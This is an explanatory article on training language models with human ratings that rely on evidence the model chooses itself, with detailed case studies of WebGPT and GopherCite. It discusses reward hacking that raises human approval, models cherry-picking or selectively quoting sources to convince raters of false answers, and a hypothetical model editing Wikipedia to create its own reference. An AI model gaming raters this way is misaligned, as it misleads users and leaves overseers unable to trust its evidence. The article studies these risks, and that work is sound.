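# Training models on human ratings that are assisted by the models' own evidence

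## How a model is trained on human ratings, and where its own evidence enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A model that has only learned to predict the next word of ordinary text tends to continue a question rather than answer it. RLHF comes later in training. People compare answers that the model has produced, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one of three kinds of late-stage training used today, alongside fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Programs can't check the answers to many factual questions, such as why the Roman Republic fell, so people have to judge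 them.

Human raters often cannot tell whether a model's answer is right. Some developers have therefore had the model supply evidence (references, quotes or arguments) with its answer, and asked raters to use that evidence when judging the answer. The developers then use the ratings to train the same model that chose the evidence.

### From comparisons to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets out the procedure in a form that several later groups adopted. To train a model to summarise Reddit posts, the researchers collected candidate summaries of each post, some from the model under training (the policy) and some from elsewhere. Paid raters compared the summaries in pairs and picked the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices, then trained the policy to score well on the reward model, and could then repeat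 the process with new samples. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same steps to general instructions with a team of about 40 contractors. To gather comparisons faster, they had each rater rank between four and nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Their raters agreed about 73% of the time, which they considered high for such an open task.

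The reward model takes in a question and an answer and returns one number, r. Only the differences between these numbers mean anything, and the standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference into a prediction:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

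Suppose a rater compares two answers to the question "Does eating carrots improve your eyesight?" Answer A is yes, because carrots supply vitamin A and eyes need it. Answer B, which is correct, is that carrots help people who are short of vitamin A but make no difference to most others. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, it predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves them closer together by a larger amount. The loss depends only on the scores and the rater's choice, so training favours the correct answer only when raters pick it.

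### Two ways of using the score

In reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Stiennon and colleagues subtract from the score a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the question, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model writes it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. An answer that has become ten times as likely incurs a penalty of 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single sort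 of answer and keeps it close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. Ouyang and colleagues kept the penalty, and in their main models added a term that rewards predicting ordinary text well, because the model had lost some skill on standard language tasks during training.

The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If A and B were the only possible answers about carrots, and equally likely at the start, then with β = 1 the trained policy would write A 73% of the time, exactly as often as raters are predicted to prefer it. With β = 0.2 it would write A more than 99% of the time, even though about one rater in four is predicted to prefer B.

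The other method, best-of-n, does not train the policy further. The policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This also moves the output away from the starting model, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 for n = 64 and only about 10 for n = 60,000.

Both methods can over-optimise the reward model. As Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies harder against one reward model, raters at first liked the summaries better and then liked them less, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to the raters' preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its labels. Under best-of-n,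 the gold score followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the trained reward model. The gold score rises, peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls, while the trained reward model's score keeps rising. In their reinforcement learning runs, the drift penalty worked like early stopping, because the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

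Part of the explanation is selection. If a score is the sum of real quality and independent noise, the highest-scoring items in a large pile are there partly by luck. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is noise. Selection alone would slow the rise in real quality but never reverse it, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either there must be another cause too or the noise departs from these simple assumptions.

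More comparisons help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. When log M is the smaller, doubling the gain achievable with a thousand comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

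### Three rewards

In both of these studies, the gold model stands in for the rater and is right by definition, but a real rater can be wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is whether the answer is correct. Researchers often establish it by asking several experts who have no time limit, which is too expensive to do in bulk. The human reward is an ordinary rater's judgement of the answer, made in limited time. The training reward is the automatic score that the policy is optimised against, usually the output of a reward model.

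Reward hacking means raising the training reward while the true reward stays the same or falls. Wen and colleagues cite a boat in a video game that circled to hit the same target repeatedly, and a summarising model that scored high on an automatic word-overlap measure with barely readable text. A person can see that either result is wrong and reject it. A hack that also raises the human reward is worse, because the people who should reject the result approve it instead.

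Better reward models and more comparisons bring the training reward closer to the human reward, but they don't correct errors in the human reward itself. If most raters believe that carrots sharpen everybody's eyesight, training on more of their comparisons makes the reward model reproduce that belief more closely.

### What a rater can check

The human reward for a factual answer may not reflect whether the answer is true, because checking takes time and knowledge, and even experts disagree. The annotators for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) verified claims in model answers from scratch at about $7.50 per claim, and one paragraph can hold several claims. In *NewsBench* (2026), domain experts who judged whether claims were factual reached an agreement of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Most of their disagreements were about how strictly to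 apply the standard, and fewer were about the facts.

A rater who has to give one overall verdict has little reason to do this work. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score model outputs for quality and a different group mark specific errors in the same outputs. Refusing to answer lowered an output's score the most, much more than a factual error did. They also compared crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful ones. The crowdworkers marked too few factual errors, especially in answers with an assertive tone.

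*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that browsed the web and collected references for its answers. The paper proposed asking raters whether a passage supports a claim, which is easier to judge than whether the claim is true. Someone with no chemistry can often see whether a paragraph contains the claim made about a chemical, and two raters can follow the same instructions for deciding. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model that backs its answers with verbatim quotes. It defines an answer as supported if the evidence is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true.

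Giving annotators the same evidence can make their labels much more consistent. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, two additional annotators relabelled 50 claims after receiving the passage on which the original judgement was based. All three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims. Some of that agreement is to be expected, because people who read the same passage tend to reach the same verdict whether or not the passage is fair. Annotators can also disagree about the same text. When annotators for *VeriTrail* (2025) checked claims against a given set of articles, their agreement was 0.68 on claims where none of them reported doubt and 0.38 on claims where at least one did.

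### The loop with evidence in it

When references are added, the policy writes an answer and picks passages to accompany it. A rater reads competing answers with their passages and decides which answer is better. The reward model receives the same material and is trained to predict the rater's decisions. Training the policy against the reward model's score then makes the approved combinations of answer and passages more probable. The policy can therefore improve its score by giving a better answer, or by choosing a more persuasive passage for the answer it would have given anyway.

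This loop rewards a policy for finding material that convinces the rater, whether or not the claim it supports is true. Often the easiest way to do this is to be right, because false claims tend to be harder to support than true ones. A policy would have to search for a long time, for example, to find a respectable page that puts Paris in Spain. But on some questions genuine, respectable passages support both sides, and the rater sees only those that the policy selected, so the policy can convince the rater of a false answer. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their own scheme, which they thought gave models an incentive to "cherry-pick references" that raters would find convincing.

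### One question by two routes

Self-supplied evidence is evidence chosen by the policy whose answer the rater is judging. Suppose answer A now comes with a sentence from a hospital's website saying that the eyes need vitamin A to see in dim light and that carrots are a good source of it. A rater with three minutes sees that the sentence fits the answer and prefers A. Two paragraphs later, the same page explains that extra vitamin A does nothing for people who already get enough, but the rater never sees this. The quoted sentence is genuine and true, but leaving out the later paragraph misleads the rater. This is called selective quotation. The reward model learns from the preference for A together with its passage, and the next version of the policy becomes more likely to produce both.

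Independent evidence comes from a source that the rated policy does not control, such as a search engine. Raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) could do their own online research on each sentence they judged, and some also had an AI fact-checking assistant. A machine can also do the checking. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI annotators with checking tools matched the reference labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. In the carrot case, a search finds the paragraph about people who already get enough vitamin A. The rater then prefers B, the reward model's loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards each other.

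Searching for independent evidence takes longer, and on many questions it doesn't improve the verdict. If the policy had given answer B and quoted that same paragraph, the rater would have reached the right verdict in seconds without searching. Independent evidence can also mislead, since a search engine may rank a bad page first. A rater who copies search terms from answer A ("vitamin A carrots eyes") also lets the policy influence the results. The advantage of an independent search is that training the policy to score higher does not change which passages the rater finds, as long as the answer doesn't influence the search, though this does not guarantee an accurate verdict.

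## WebGPT: answers rated with references the model collected

The practice of rating answers using references the model collected goes back to WebGPT, which OpenAI built in 2021. Metzler and colleagues had suggested the idea earlier that year, and Nakano and colleagues turned it into a working training method. They trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to research questions on the web. They used three sizes of the model, the largest with 175 billion parameters. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and a good answer usually takes a paragraph.

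### From a question to an answer with references

WebGPT uses a text-only browser. At each step the model receives a written summary containing the question, the text at its current place on the page and a record of its past actions, and it replies with a single command. It can search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back or quote from the page. It has no record of earlier steps beyond the summary. Invalid output has no effect but uses up a step, and the model had at most 100 steps in the final tests.

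The model collects evidence with the Quote command. It writes the command followed by some text, and the software looks for that text on the current page, ignoring capitalization and spacing. If the text is there, the software stores it with the page's title and domain name. This prevents the model from inventing quotations, but the model still chooses the page and where the passage starts and stops.

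Browsing ends when the model issues a stop command or runs out of steps or room for references. If it has stored at least one passage, it then receives the question and the passages and writes its answer, citing by number the passages it relies on. The software doesn't check the answer against the passages, so the answer can cite a genuine quotation and still misreport it.

For a randomly chosen question, about why people decided that certain words were "bad", the model stored five passages from three websites, including three passages from one Vermont Public Radio page. The answer cites only two passages, both from the radio page, and its last sentence closely follows the wording of one, so a rater can check that sentence in seconds.

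The developers hid Reddit and Quora from the model, along with any page that shared ten words in a row with the question, so that it couldn't copy a ready-made answer. They also gave it no way to fill in web forms. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to edit Wikipedia could write its own reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behaviour if the model happened to try it.

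### How raters judged support

Contractors supplied 6,209 demonstrations, in which they answered questions themselves using the same browser through a graphical interface. They also supplied 21,548 comparisons, in which they chose between two answers to the same question, each with its own references. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 5,100 hours. There were 56 contractors, most with a university degree, and five of them produced about half of the data.

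For each comparison, the rater read the first answer and its references, rated the trustworthiness of the references that the answer relied on, and marked how well each claim was supported and how relevant it was to the question. The rater did the same for the second answer, then compared the two on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence. Finally, the rater gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale. For this verdict, the instructions put unsupported information first and whether the answer dealt with the core question second.

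A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective, and no step in the procedure required them to read the rest of the quoted page. A rater who followed every instruction could therefore accept a false claim if a reliable-looking passage supported it.

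Little of this detailed rating work affected training. For most of the project, raters could skip everything but the overall verdict in nine out of ten tasks. The researchers trained the reward model on the overall verdict alone, and merged "much better" with "better". A rater's doubts about a source therefore affected training only when they changed which answer the rater preferred. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy.

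The reward model received the question, the stored passages with their page titles and domain names, and the answer, sometimes cut short to fit. It did not receive the rest of the page, so it could not detect an omission like the one in the carrot example.

### What the ratings added

The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrators. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons and optimised against it using the two methods described earlier, reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers from the 175-billion-parameter imitation model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little beyond best-of-64 alone.

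Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. With 64 attempts the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model can judge afterwards which visits were useful. Reinforcement learning may also have over-optimised the reward model, whose training data came mainly from the imitation model and from best-of-n. Best-of-64 uses the ratings to filter 64 browsing sessions, each with its own set of passages.

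The collected passages appear to have affected the scores considerably. In the researchers' analysis, writing the answer explained only slightly more of the variation in reward model scores than browsing did. They used this finding to make reinforcement learning more efficient by having the model write 15 extra answers from the same passages after each browsing session. As a result, the model got far more practice at writing answers than at choosing evidence.

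Raters also preferred the best-of-64 model's answers to its human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds across these comparisons, the 56% and 68% figures imply that the imitation model alone would have beaten the demonstrators only about 37% of the time, so selection by the reward model would account for the whole lead. But these raters followed the same procedure as the raters whose comparisons trained the reward model. If the reward model had learned to favour one-sided but convincing references, such references would have raised this score too.

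A second test avoided that problem. The researchers removed all references from WebGPT's answers and hired new contractors to compare them with the highest-voted replies on Reddit. Short new instructions asked the raters to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious. They preferred WebGPT 69% of the time, whereas the best earlier system, built by Krishna and colleagues, had won 23% of such comparisons. Since the model's references had no direct influence on the verdicts, this is decent evidence that its answers were good. Nakano and colleagues trusted this result less than the 56%, because checking facts often takes expertise even with a search engine, WebGPT's style differed from Reddit's, and many Reddit questions attract only a few careless replies.

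### Truthfulness

Neither preference test measures truth directly, so the researchers also used *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is true but uninformative. The human baseline came from one person who had internet access and a suggested two minutes per question.

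| | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, with a prompt that encourages truthfulness | 58% | 21% |
| WebGPT, best of 64 | 75% | 54% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |

The larger gain is in the right-hand column. GPT-3 with this prompt declined to comment on 49% of the questions, whereas WebGPT almost always tried to answer. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, WebGPT sensibly replied that you might cut yourself, but its answer to another question claimed that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources on these questions, which they attribute to the questions being unlike those in its training.

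The comparison with GPT-3 somewhat favors WebGPT. When Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA, they tested some questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, so the set is harder for GPT-3 than a neutral one would be. Larger versions of WebGPT more often gave answers that were both true and informative, while larger versions of GPT-3 did not. But the researchers also let the larger WebGPT versions choose from more samples (4, 16 and 64), so the versions differed in more than size. Evans, Lin and Hilton, comparing models in February 2022, calculated that the largest WebGPT used about 3,700 times as much computation per answer as the smallest, while the ratio for GPT-3 was about 230. The benchmark is also dated, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably came close to human performance on a version with two options per question, as reported in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*.

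It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the ratings. Unlike GPT-3, WebGPT had web access, learned from demonstrations and used a reward model to choose among its answers, and the researchers reported no TruthfulQA score for the imitation model alone. On TriviaQA, a collection of short trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 58.7% correctly after a little training on the format. It answered 69.5% correctly when the researchers also gave it the imitation model's output, with no selection by the reward model. Web access and imitation were therefore enough to raise accuracy by about 11 points on easy factual questions, and may account for much of the improvement on TruthfulQA.

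### The case for references

Nakano and colleagues gave three reasons for having the model collect references. First, raters can judge whether a claim is supported more accurately than whether it is true, which is the argument described in the previous section. Second, raters agree more often when the procedure for judging support is unambiguous, so fewer comparisons are needed. Third, references make answers more transparent, because anyone can inspect the browsing session and follow up the sources, while GPT-3 gives no indication of where an answer came from. Hilton, one of the project's leaders, later made a similar case in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, where he wrote that retrieving documents had made better evaluation of factual accuracy possible.

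These reasons are plausible, and the first two could be tested by having raters judge the same answers with and without references, but the researchers did not report such an experiment. Two raters agreed 73% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement, and raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' raters also agreed about 73% of the time, without any references to consult. These figures alone give no sign of the expected benefit, though references may still have made a difference, since the tasks differed.

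The evidence on hallucinations, false statements that look plausible at a glance, is also incomplete. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT produced fewer of them than GPT-3 on ELI5 questions, but they did not test this directly because their raters found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. They relied instead on earlier work showing that retrieval reduces hallucination, and on their raters' judgment that WebGPT was about as accurate as the demonstrators. A direct test would also have been difficult because GPT-3 supplies no references, so raters would have had to check its answers unaided. WebGPT's errors were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining its sources. A rater who has the source passage should be able to catch such errors, but the study did not measure how often raters did.

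In a small project, *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models* (2024), Dunn reviewed the contractors' instructions and found many cases where they were ambiguous or led to a misleading final rating. He then wrote stricter procedures and tried to get false claims of his own past them. One procedure required a reputable source, another required several, and the strictest also required the evaluator to find a further reputable source. The claim that scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition (paranormal knowledge of the future) passed even the strictest procedure. Dunn found direct or indirect support for it in a reference dictionary, a news article from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and two books by academics.

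Dunn was looking for failures, and he counted a source as supporting a claim whenever someone could reasonably read it that way. His example therefore shows that such claims exist, but gives little evidence of how common they are. He still recommended several reliable sources plus an independent check as the better way to evaluate the models of the time. WebGPT required only one reference, and the precognition case suggests that a careful rater can approve a false answer even when every source is genuine and respectable.

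### The warning, and the early signs

Nakano and colleagues argued for using references, but also warned that the procedure rewards cherry-picking. They expected the problem to grow as models became more capable and questions harder or more subjective. In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI predicted that citations from models would eventually not be enough to evaluate factual accuracy. As a possible remedy, the researchers proposed debate, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim.

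This warning follows from the set-up, because the reward model receives only the passages that the policy has chosen. Nakano and colleagues also wrote that there were already early signs of cherry-picking, citing WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into questions. OpenAI's announcement mentioned some questions about boats in this context, and Hilton wrote that there were signs that optimising human judgements was breaking down. The behaviour matters because, as Yu, Min and colleagues (2023) point out in *CREPE*, people often ask questions that rest on a false assumption, particularly about unfamiliar topics.

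This is weak evidence, though, that WebGPT had learned to select references to suit its raters. GPT-3 already accepted the premises of loaded questions before any training on ratings. In one example that Lin and colleagues published, it was asked "Who really caused 9/11?" and answered that the US government did. Nakano and colleagues expected GPT-3's biases to carry over into what WebGPT searched for and what it kept.

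The search engine could have the same effect. A search for "precognition" returns mostly favourable pages, and Dunn suspected this is because believers use the word more than sceptics do. A model that copies its search terms from a loaded question will tend to find pages that share the question's assumption, even if it quotes them fairly.

The ratings could also have encouraged the behaviour without any cherry-picking. Raters gave high priority to whether an answer addressed the core question, and an answer that rejects the question's premise may seem not to address it.

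An experiment on weddings favours the first two explanations. The researchers collected 64 answers from the imitation model to "What does a wedding look like?". Twenty mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on any other named culture. The reward model played no part in producing these answers, so the bias towards America came from GPT-3, the demonstrations or the search results. The answer that the reward model scored highest said there is no standard wedding, but was referring only to American weddings. A reward model can evidently give a high score to a biased answer even when it did not create the bias, although one question can't show whether selecting answers by their scores makes the bias stronger.

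The researchers also directly tested the effect of a question's stance, using 10 conspiracy theories and 10 common misconceptions. For each they wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question. On carrots and seeing in the dark, for example, they asked whether carrots could really help (sceptical), whether they do help (neutral) and how many a person should eat (affirming). They put the questions to all three sizes of WebGPT and checked the central claims of each answer. They counted an answer as inaccurate if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of its claims.

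Affirming questions tended to draw inaccurate answers more often than the others, but Nakano and colleagues called this only suggestive because there were so few questions. They also recorded whether each answer affirmed or rejected the belief behind the question. All three models rejected the belief more often than they affirmed it, and the larger models did so by a wider margin. The researchers found no clear evidence that the question's stance affected how often the models agreed with the belief. If WebGPT had learned to tell people what their questions implied they wanted to hear, one would expect affirming questions to produce more agreement.

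All three models in this experiment used best-of-n, and the researchers did not ask the imitation model alone or GPT-3 the same questions. The results therefore can't separate the effect of the ratings from what the models already did. To separate them, one could give the imitation model loaded questions, compare its single answers with the best of 64, and read the full pages behind each set of quotations. If the winning answers left out contrary passages more often than the average answer did, that would be evidence of cherry-picking.

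## GopherCite: answers rated with a verbatim quote

In March 2022, a few months after WebGPT, DeepMind released GopherCite. Menick and colleagues trained it from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, to answer a question with a short claim and one quotation from a web page. Its raters compared one claim with one quote, so they had much less to read than WebGPT's raters, who had to match the claims in a whole paragraph to several passages. This let the researchers measure how often the evidence supported an individual claim. On one set of questions they also checked whether the same claims were true, and the two results differed widely.

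### How the model writes a claim and a quote

GopherCite's software sends the user's question to Google Search and fetches up to ten of the top pages. The model does not browse and has no control over which pages the search returns. On each attempt, it reads one page, or as much of it as fits in roughly 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and writes a response. It chooses which words from the page to show the rater, so the quote is still evidence the model supplies itself.

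The model writes its response as a single string, with special markers separating the claim, the title of the page and the quote, in that order. Since a language model writes from left to right, the order splits the probability of a response into two factors:

P(answer, quote | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(quote | answer, question, c)

Here c is the page text that the model can read. The model writes the answer first, and then a quote that has to fit it. If the model has read the hospital's page about carrots and started with "yes", the second factor favours a sentence that goes with "yes", such as the one about vitamin A and dim light. The page can still influence the answer, because c also appears in the first factor. But Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that the quote reflects the model's reason for its answer.

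Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety research podcast AXRP, told Geoffrey Irving, one of the project's supervisors, in episode 16 (2022) that he worried the training objective amounted to inventing convincing-sounding evidence for an answer the model had already given. Irving replied that the developers at least know which page the model was shown, and that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings might eventually show where an answer came from. He also said that one quote was never meant to be enough.

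After its first stage of training, the model reproduced quotes perfectly about 75% of the time, so the researchers added constrained sampling, which limits the tokens it can choose. The model can write any claim, but it must then copy the title of a page it was reading. Within the quote, it can only continue a passage from that page, begin another passage from it or end the quote. To continue a passage after "carrots are a good", for instance, it must choose a word that follows those words somewhere on the page.

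A quote can therefore skip text in the middle, and some of the examples the researchers wrote to show Gopher the format contain an ellipsis. Their implementation was a prototype that allowed some errors, so during reinforcement learning they also penalised responses with an inexact quote, a wrong title or no quote.

### What raters judged

Raters saw a question and two responses. Each response had its claim in one box and its page title and quote in another. Raters answered two questions about each response, then chose the response they preferred.

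A claim was plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation. It was not plausible if it was off-topic or incoherent, or if the rater couldn't tell whether it made sense as a reply. A claim was supported if the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". It was not supported if the rater knew the claim was false or needed any more information to be convinced.

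A response can pass one test and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page that uses those words. Raters marked this supported but not plausible, since it doesn't answer the question. When asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team, GopherCite correctly answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence about the town's team. Raters marked this plausible but not supported, presumably because the quote mentions neither the county nor the river.

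The researchers told raters that the answers came from an untrustworthy model. They also told raters not to look anything up, to treat every quote as a genuine passage from Wikipedia, and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. The interface showed no web addresses, although many of the quotes came from other sites. Raters were therefore judging whether the answer followed from the quote, with little chance to judge whether the quote was reliable.

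If only one response was both plausible and supported, raters had to prefer it. Otherwise they chose for themselves, with some suggested criteria. One was to favour responses that need less reading, for example because the evidence is shorter. This saves raters time, but when both responses are acceptable, it could also lead them to prefer a quote that is shorter because it leaves out a qualification.

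Menick and colleagues required raters to have a degree, speak English as a first language, and agree with the researchers' verdicts at least 85% of the time on a test. Of the first 100 people to take the test, 24 passed, and the pool eventually grew to 113. All the human ratings used in training came from this pool.

### From ratings to a reward

WebGPT was first trained to imitate human demonstrators, but GopherCite had no demonstrators to imitate. The researchers showed Gopher a few examples of answers with supporting quotes, had it generate tens of thousands of responses, and asked contractors which were good. They then trained Gopher briefly on about 5,000 responses that raters had found both plausible and supported. This supervised model produced new responses for raters to compare, and the researchers repeated the cycle several times.

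The reward model, a smaller version of Gopher with 7 billion parameters, learned from 33,242 comparisons. Raters supplied 27,425 of these, and the researchers built the other 5,817 automatically from FEVER, a collection of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. Some of the automatic comparisons paired a "yes" answer with a "no" answer and gave both the same quote. Others repeated the same answer, once with a real supporting quote and once with a fake quote made of random sentences. When the researchers rated 50 of the automatic comparisons by hand, they agreed with the automatic preference 87% of the time. The reward model learned to predict which response raters would prefer and whether a response was both supported and plausible, with equal weight on the two tasks.

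GopherCite's reward model received the question, the claim, the title and the selected quote. Like WebGPT's reward model, it did not receive the rest of the page, which only the policy read. Menick and colleagues designed it this way so that the reward model would have the same information as a human user.

Showing the whole page only to the reward model would probably not help much, because the model learns to predict the choices of raters who never saw the page, and those choices carry no information about what the quote left out. The raters would have to read the page too, which would use up much of the time that the quote saves. Filan raised this trade-off in the AXRP interview, and Irving answered that other designs might improve ratings without taking more time. For example, a model could point the rater to the one part of the instructions that matters most for the answer being rated.

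The researchers used the reward model's score in three ways. The first was best-of-n, which they call reranking, with up to 64 responses. The responses are generated from the retrieved pages in turn, so the score also helps to choose the page. The second was reinforcement learning with the usual drift penalty. The third was abstention, in which the system replies "I don't know" when its best response scores below a fixed threshold.

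### Results on ordinary questions

The main tests used questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual queries that people typed into Google, and ELI5, the Reddit collection that WebGPT used. The researchers removed Natural Questions items that overlapped with the training data, which left 307, and reported results on the 115 for which they had ratings of every system. From ELI5, they kept questions whose top Reddit answer included a link and was of moderate length, and reported results on 121. They note that this filtering made the questions easier to answer with evidence, but also made the Reddit answers better than average.

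The table gives the share of responses that a majority of raters found both supported and plausible.

| | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best automatic baseline | 58.3% | 42.1% |
| Supervised model, one response | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one response | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
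| Reference answer with evidence chosen by a person | 83.5% | none available |

With so few questions, the 90% confidence intervals extend about six to eight points either way, so GopherCite's 80.0% and the human 83.5% are not clearly different. The researchers also chose 64 and 16 samples because those settings gave the best results on the same questions, which slightly inflates the two headline results. Even so, the improvement from selection is too large to be due to chance. As with WebGPT, picking the best of many responses raised the ratings more than reinforcement learning did. On ELI5, however, the share of plausible responses from the reinforcement-learning model fell as it was allowed more attempts, which may be a sign of over-optimisation.

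Some of the baselines show how much the rating depends on the quote. The researchers took the reference answers to Natural Questions, which human annotators had written, and changed only the evidence. Raters found 3.5% of the answers supported and plausible when the evidence was a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, 19.1% when it was the article's first sentence, 51.3% when it was the sentence that best matched the question and answer by word overlap, and 83.5% when it was the paragraph an annotator had picked. A policy that learns to quote better can therefore improve its score greatly without getting more questions right.

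On Natural Questions, raters preferred GopherCite's best responses over the human reference answers 49.5% of the time. They preferred GopherCite over the top Reddit answers 42.9% of the time, often because of how an answer was structured rather than what it claimed.

Abstention raised the scores considerably. When the system attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers to Natural Questions and more than 80% of its answers to ELI5 were supported and plausible. But it also withheld good answers. Out of 100 Natural Questions, it would give about 80 good answers by attempting them all and about 63 by attempting 70, so abstaining loses 17 good answers and avoids 13 bad ones. The tradeoff is better on ELI5, where abstaining loses 11 good answers and avoids 19 bad ones. In both cases, the threshold removes answers that the reward model predicts raters will reject, so it filters out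 false answers only to the extent that raters reject them.

None of these figures measures accuracy. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) wrote in DeepMind's announcement, *GopherCite*, that participants had found the model's answers to factual questions correct, with satisfactory evidence, about 80% of the time. But the participants had judged only whether the answers were plausible and supported. When Filan asked how many of the plausible and supported answers were correct, Irving said the team had not made a good estimate, though he thought false ones were quite rare. For Natural Questions, at least, the team could have compared the model's answers with the reference answers.

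### What exact matching can check

Constrained sampling prevents invented quotes, so a reader can trust that a quoted sentence exists. When asked how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics, the original Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia sentence that gives 1932 and 1980. A reader can settle the question by reading that sentence. Without constrained sampling, a model could have invented a sentence to support 1936.

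A quote can match its source exactly and still not be enough to establish the claim. Models can now produce genuine quotes reliably without constrained sampling, but they still often quote too little. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, gave them the relevant sections of medical guidelines, and told them to attach a verbatim quote to every claim. Eleven of the models attached genuine quotes to more than 90% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0%, but its quotes fully supported only 37.1%. In one case it wrote that a woman should be advised to take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the recommendation it quoted didn't mention 12 weeks. GPT-5 mini did best, with quotes that fully supported 78.3% of its claims.

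In most of these failures, the quotes left out supporting evidence that was in the guidelines. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the guideline sections for the missing evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A strict rater would therefore have rejected many claims that the guidelines do support. A language model judged whether the claims were supported, but it agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases.

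The opposite error, a quote that convinces the rater of something false, is harder to detect. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that sounds persuasive to a reader who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it. An exact quotation from that study passes every automatic check. They suggest that an adversary could expose such cases by quoting evidence against the claim. A quote can also make one side of an unsettled dispute look like fact.

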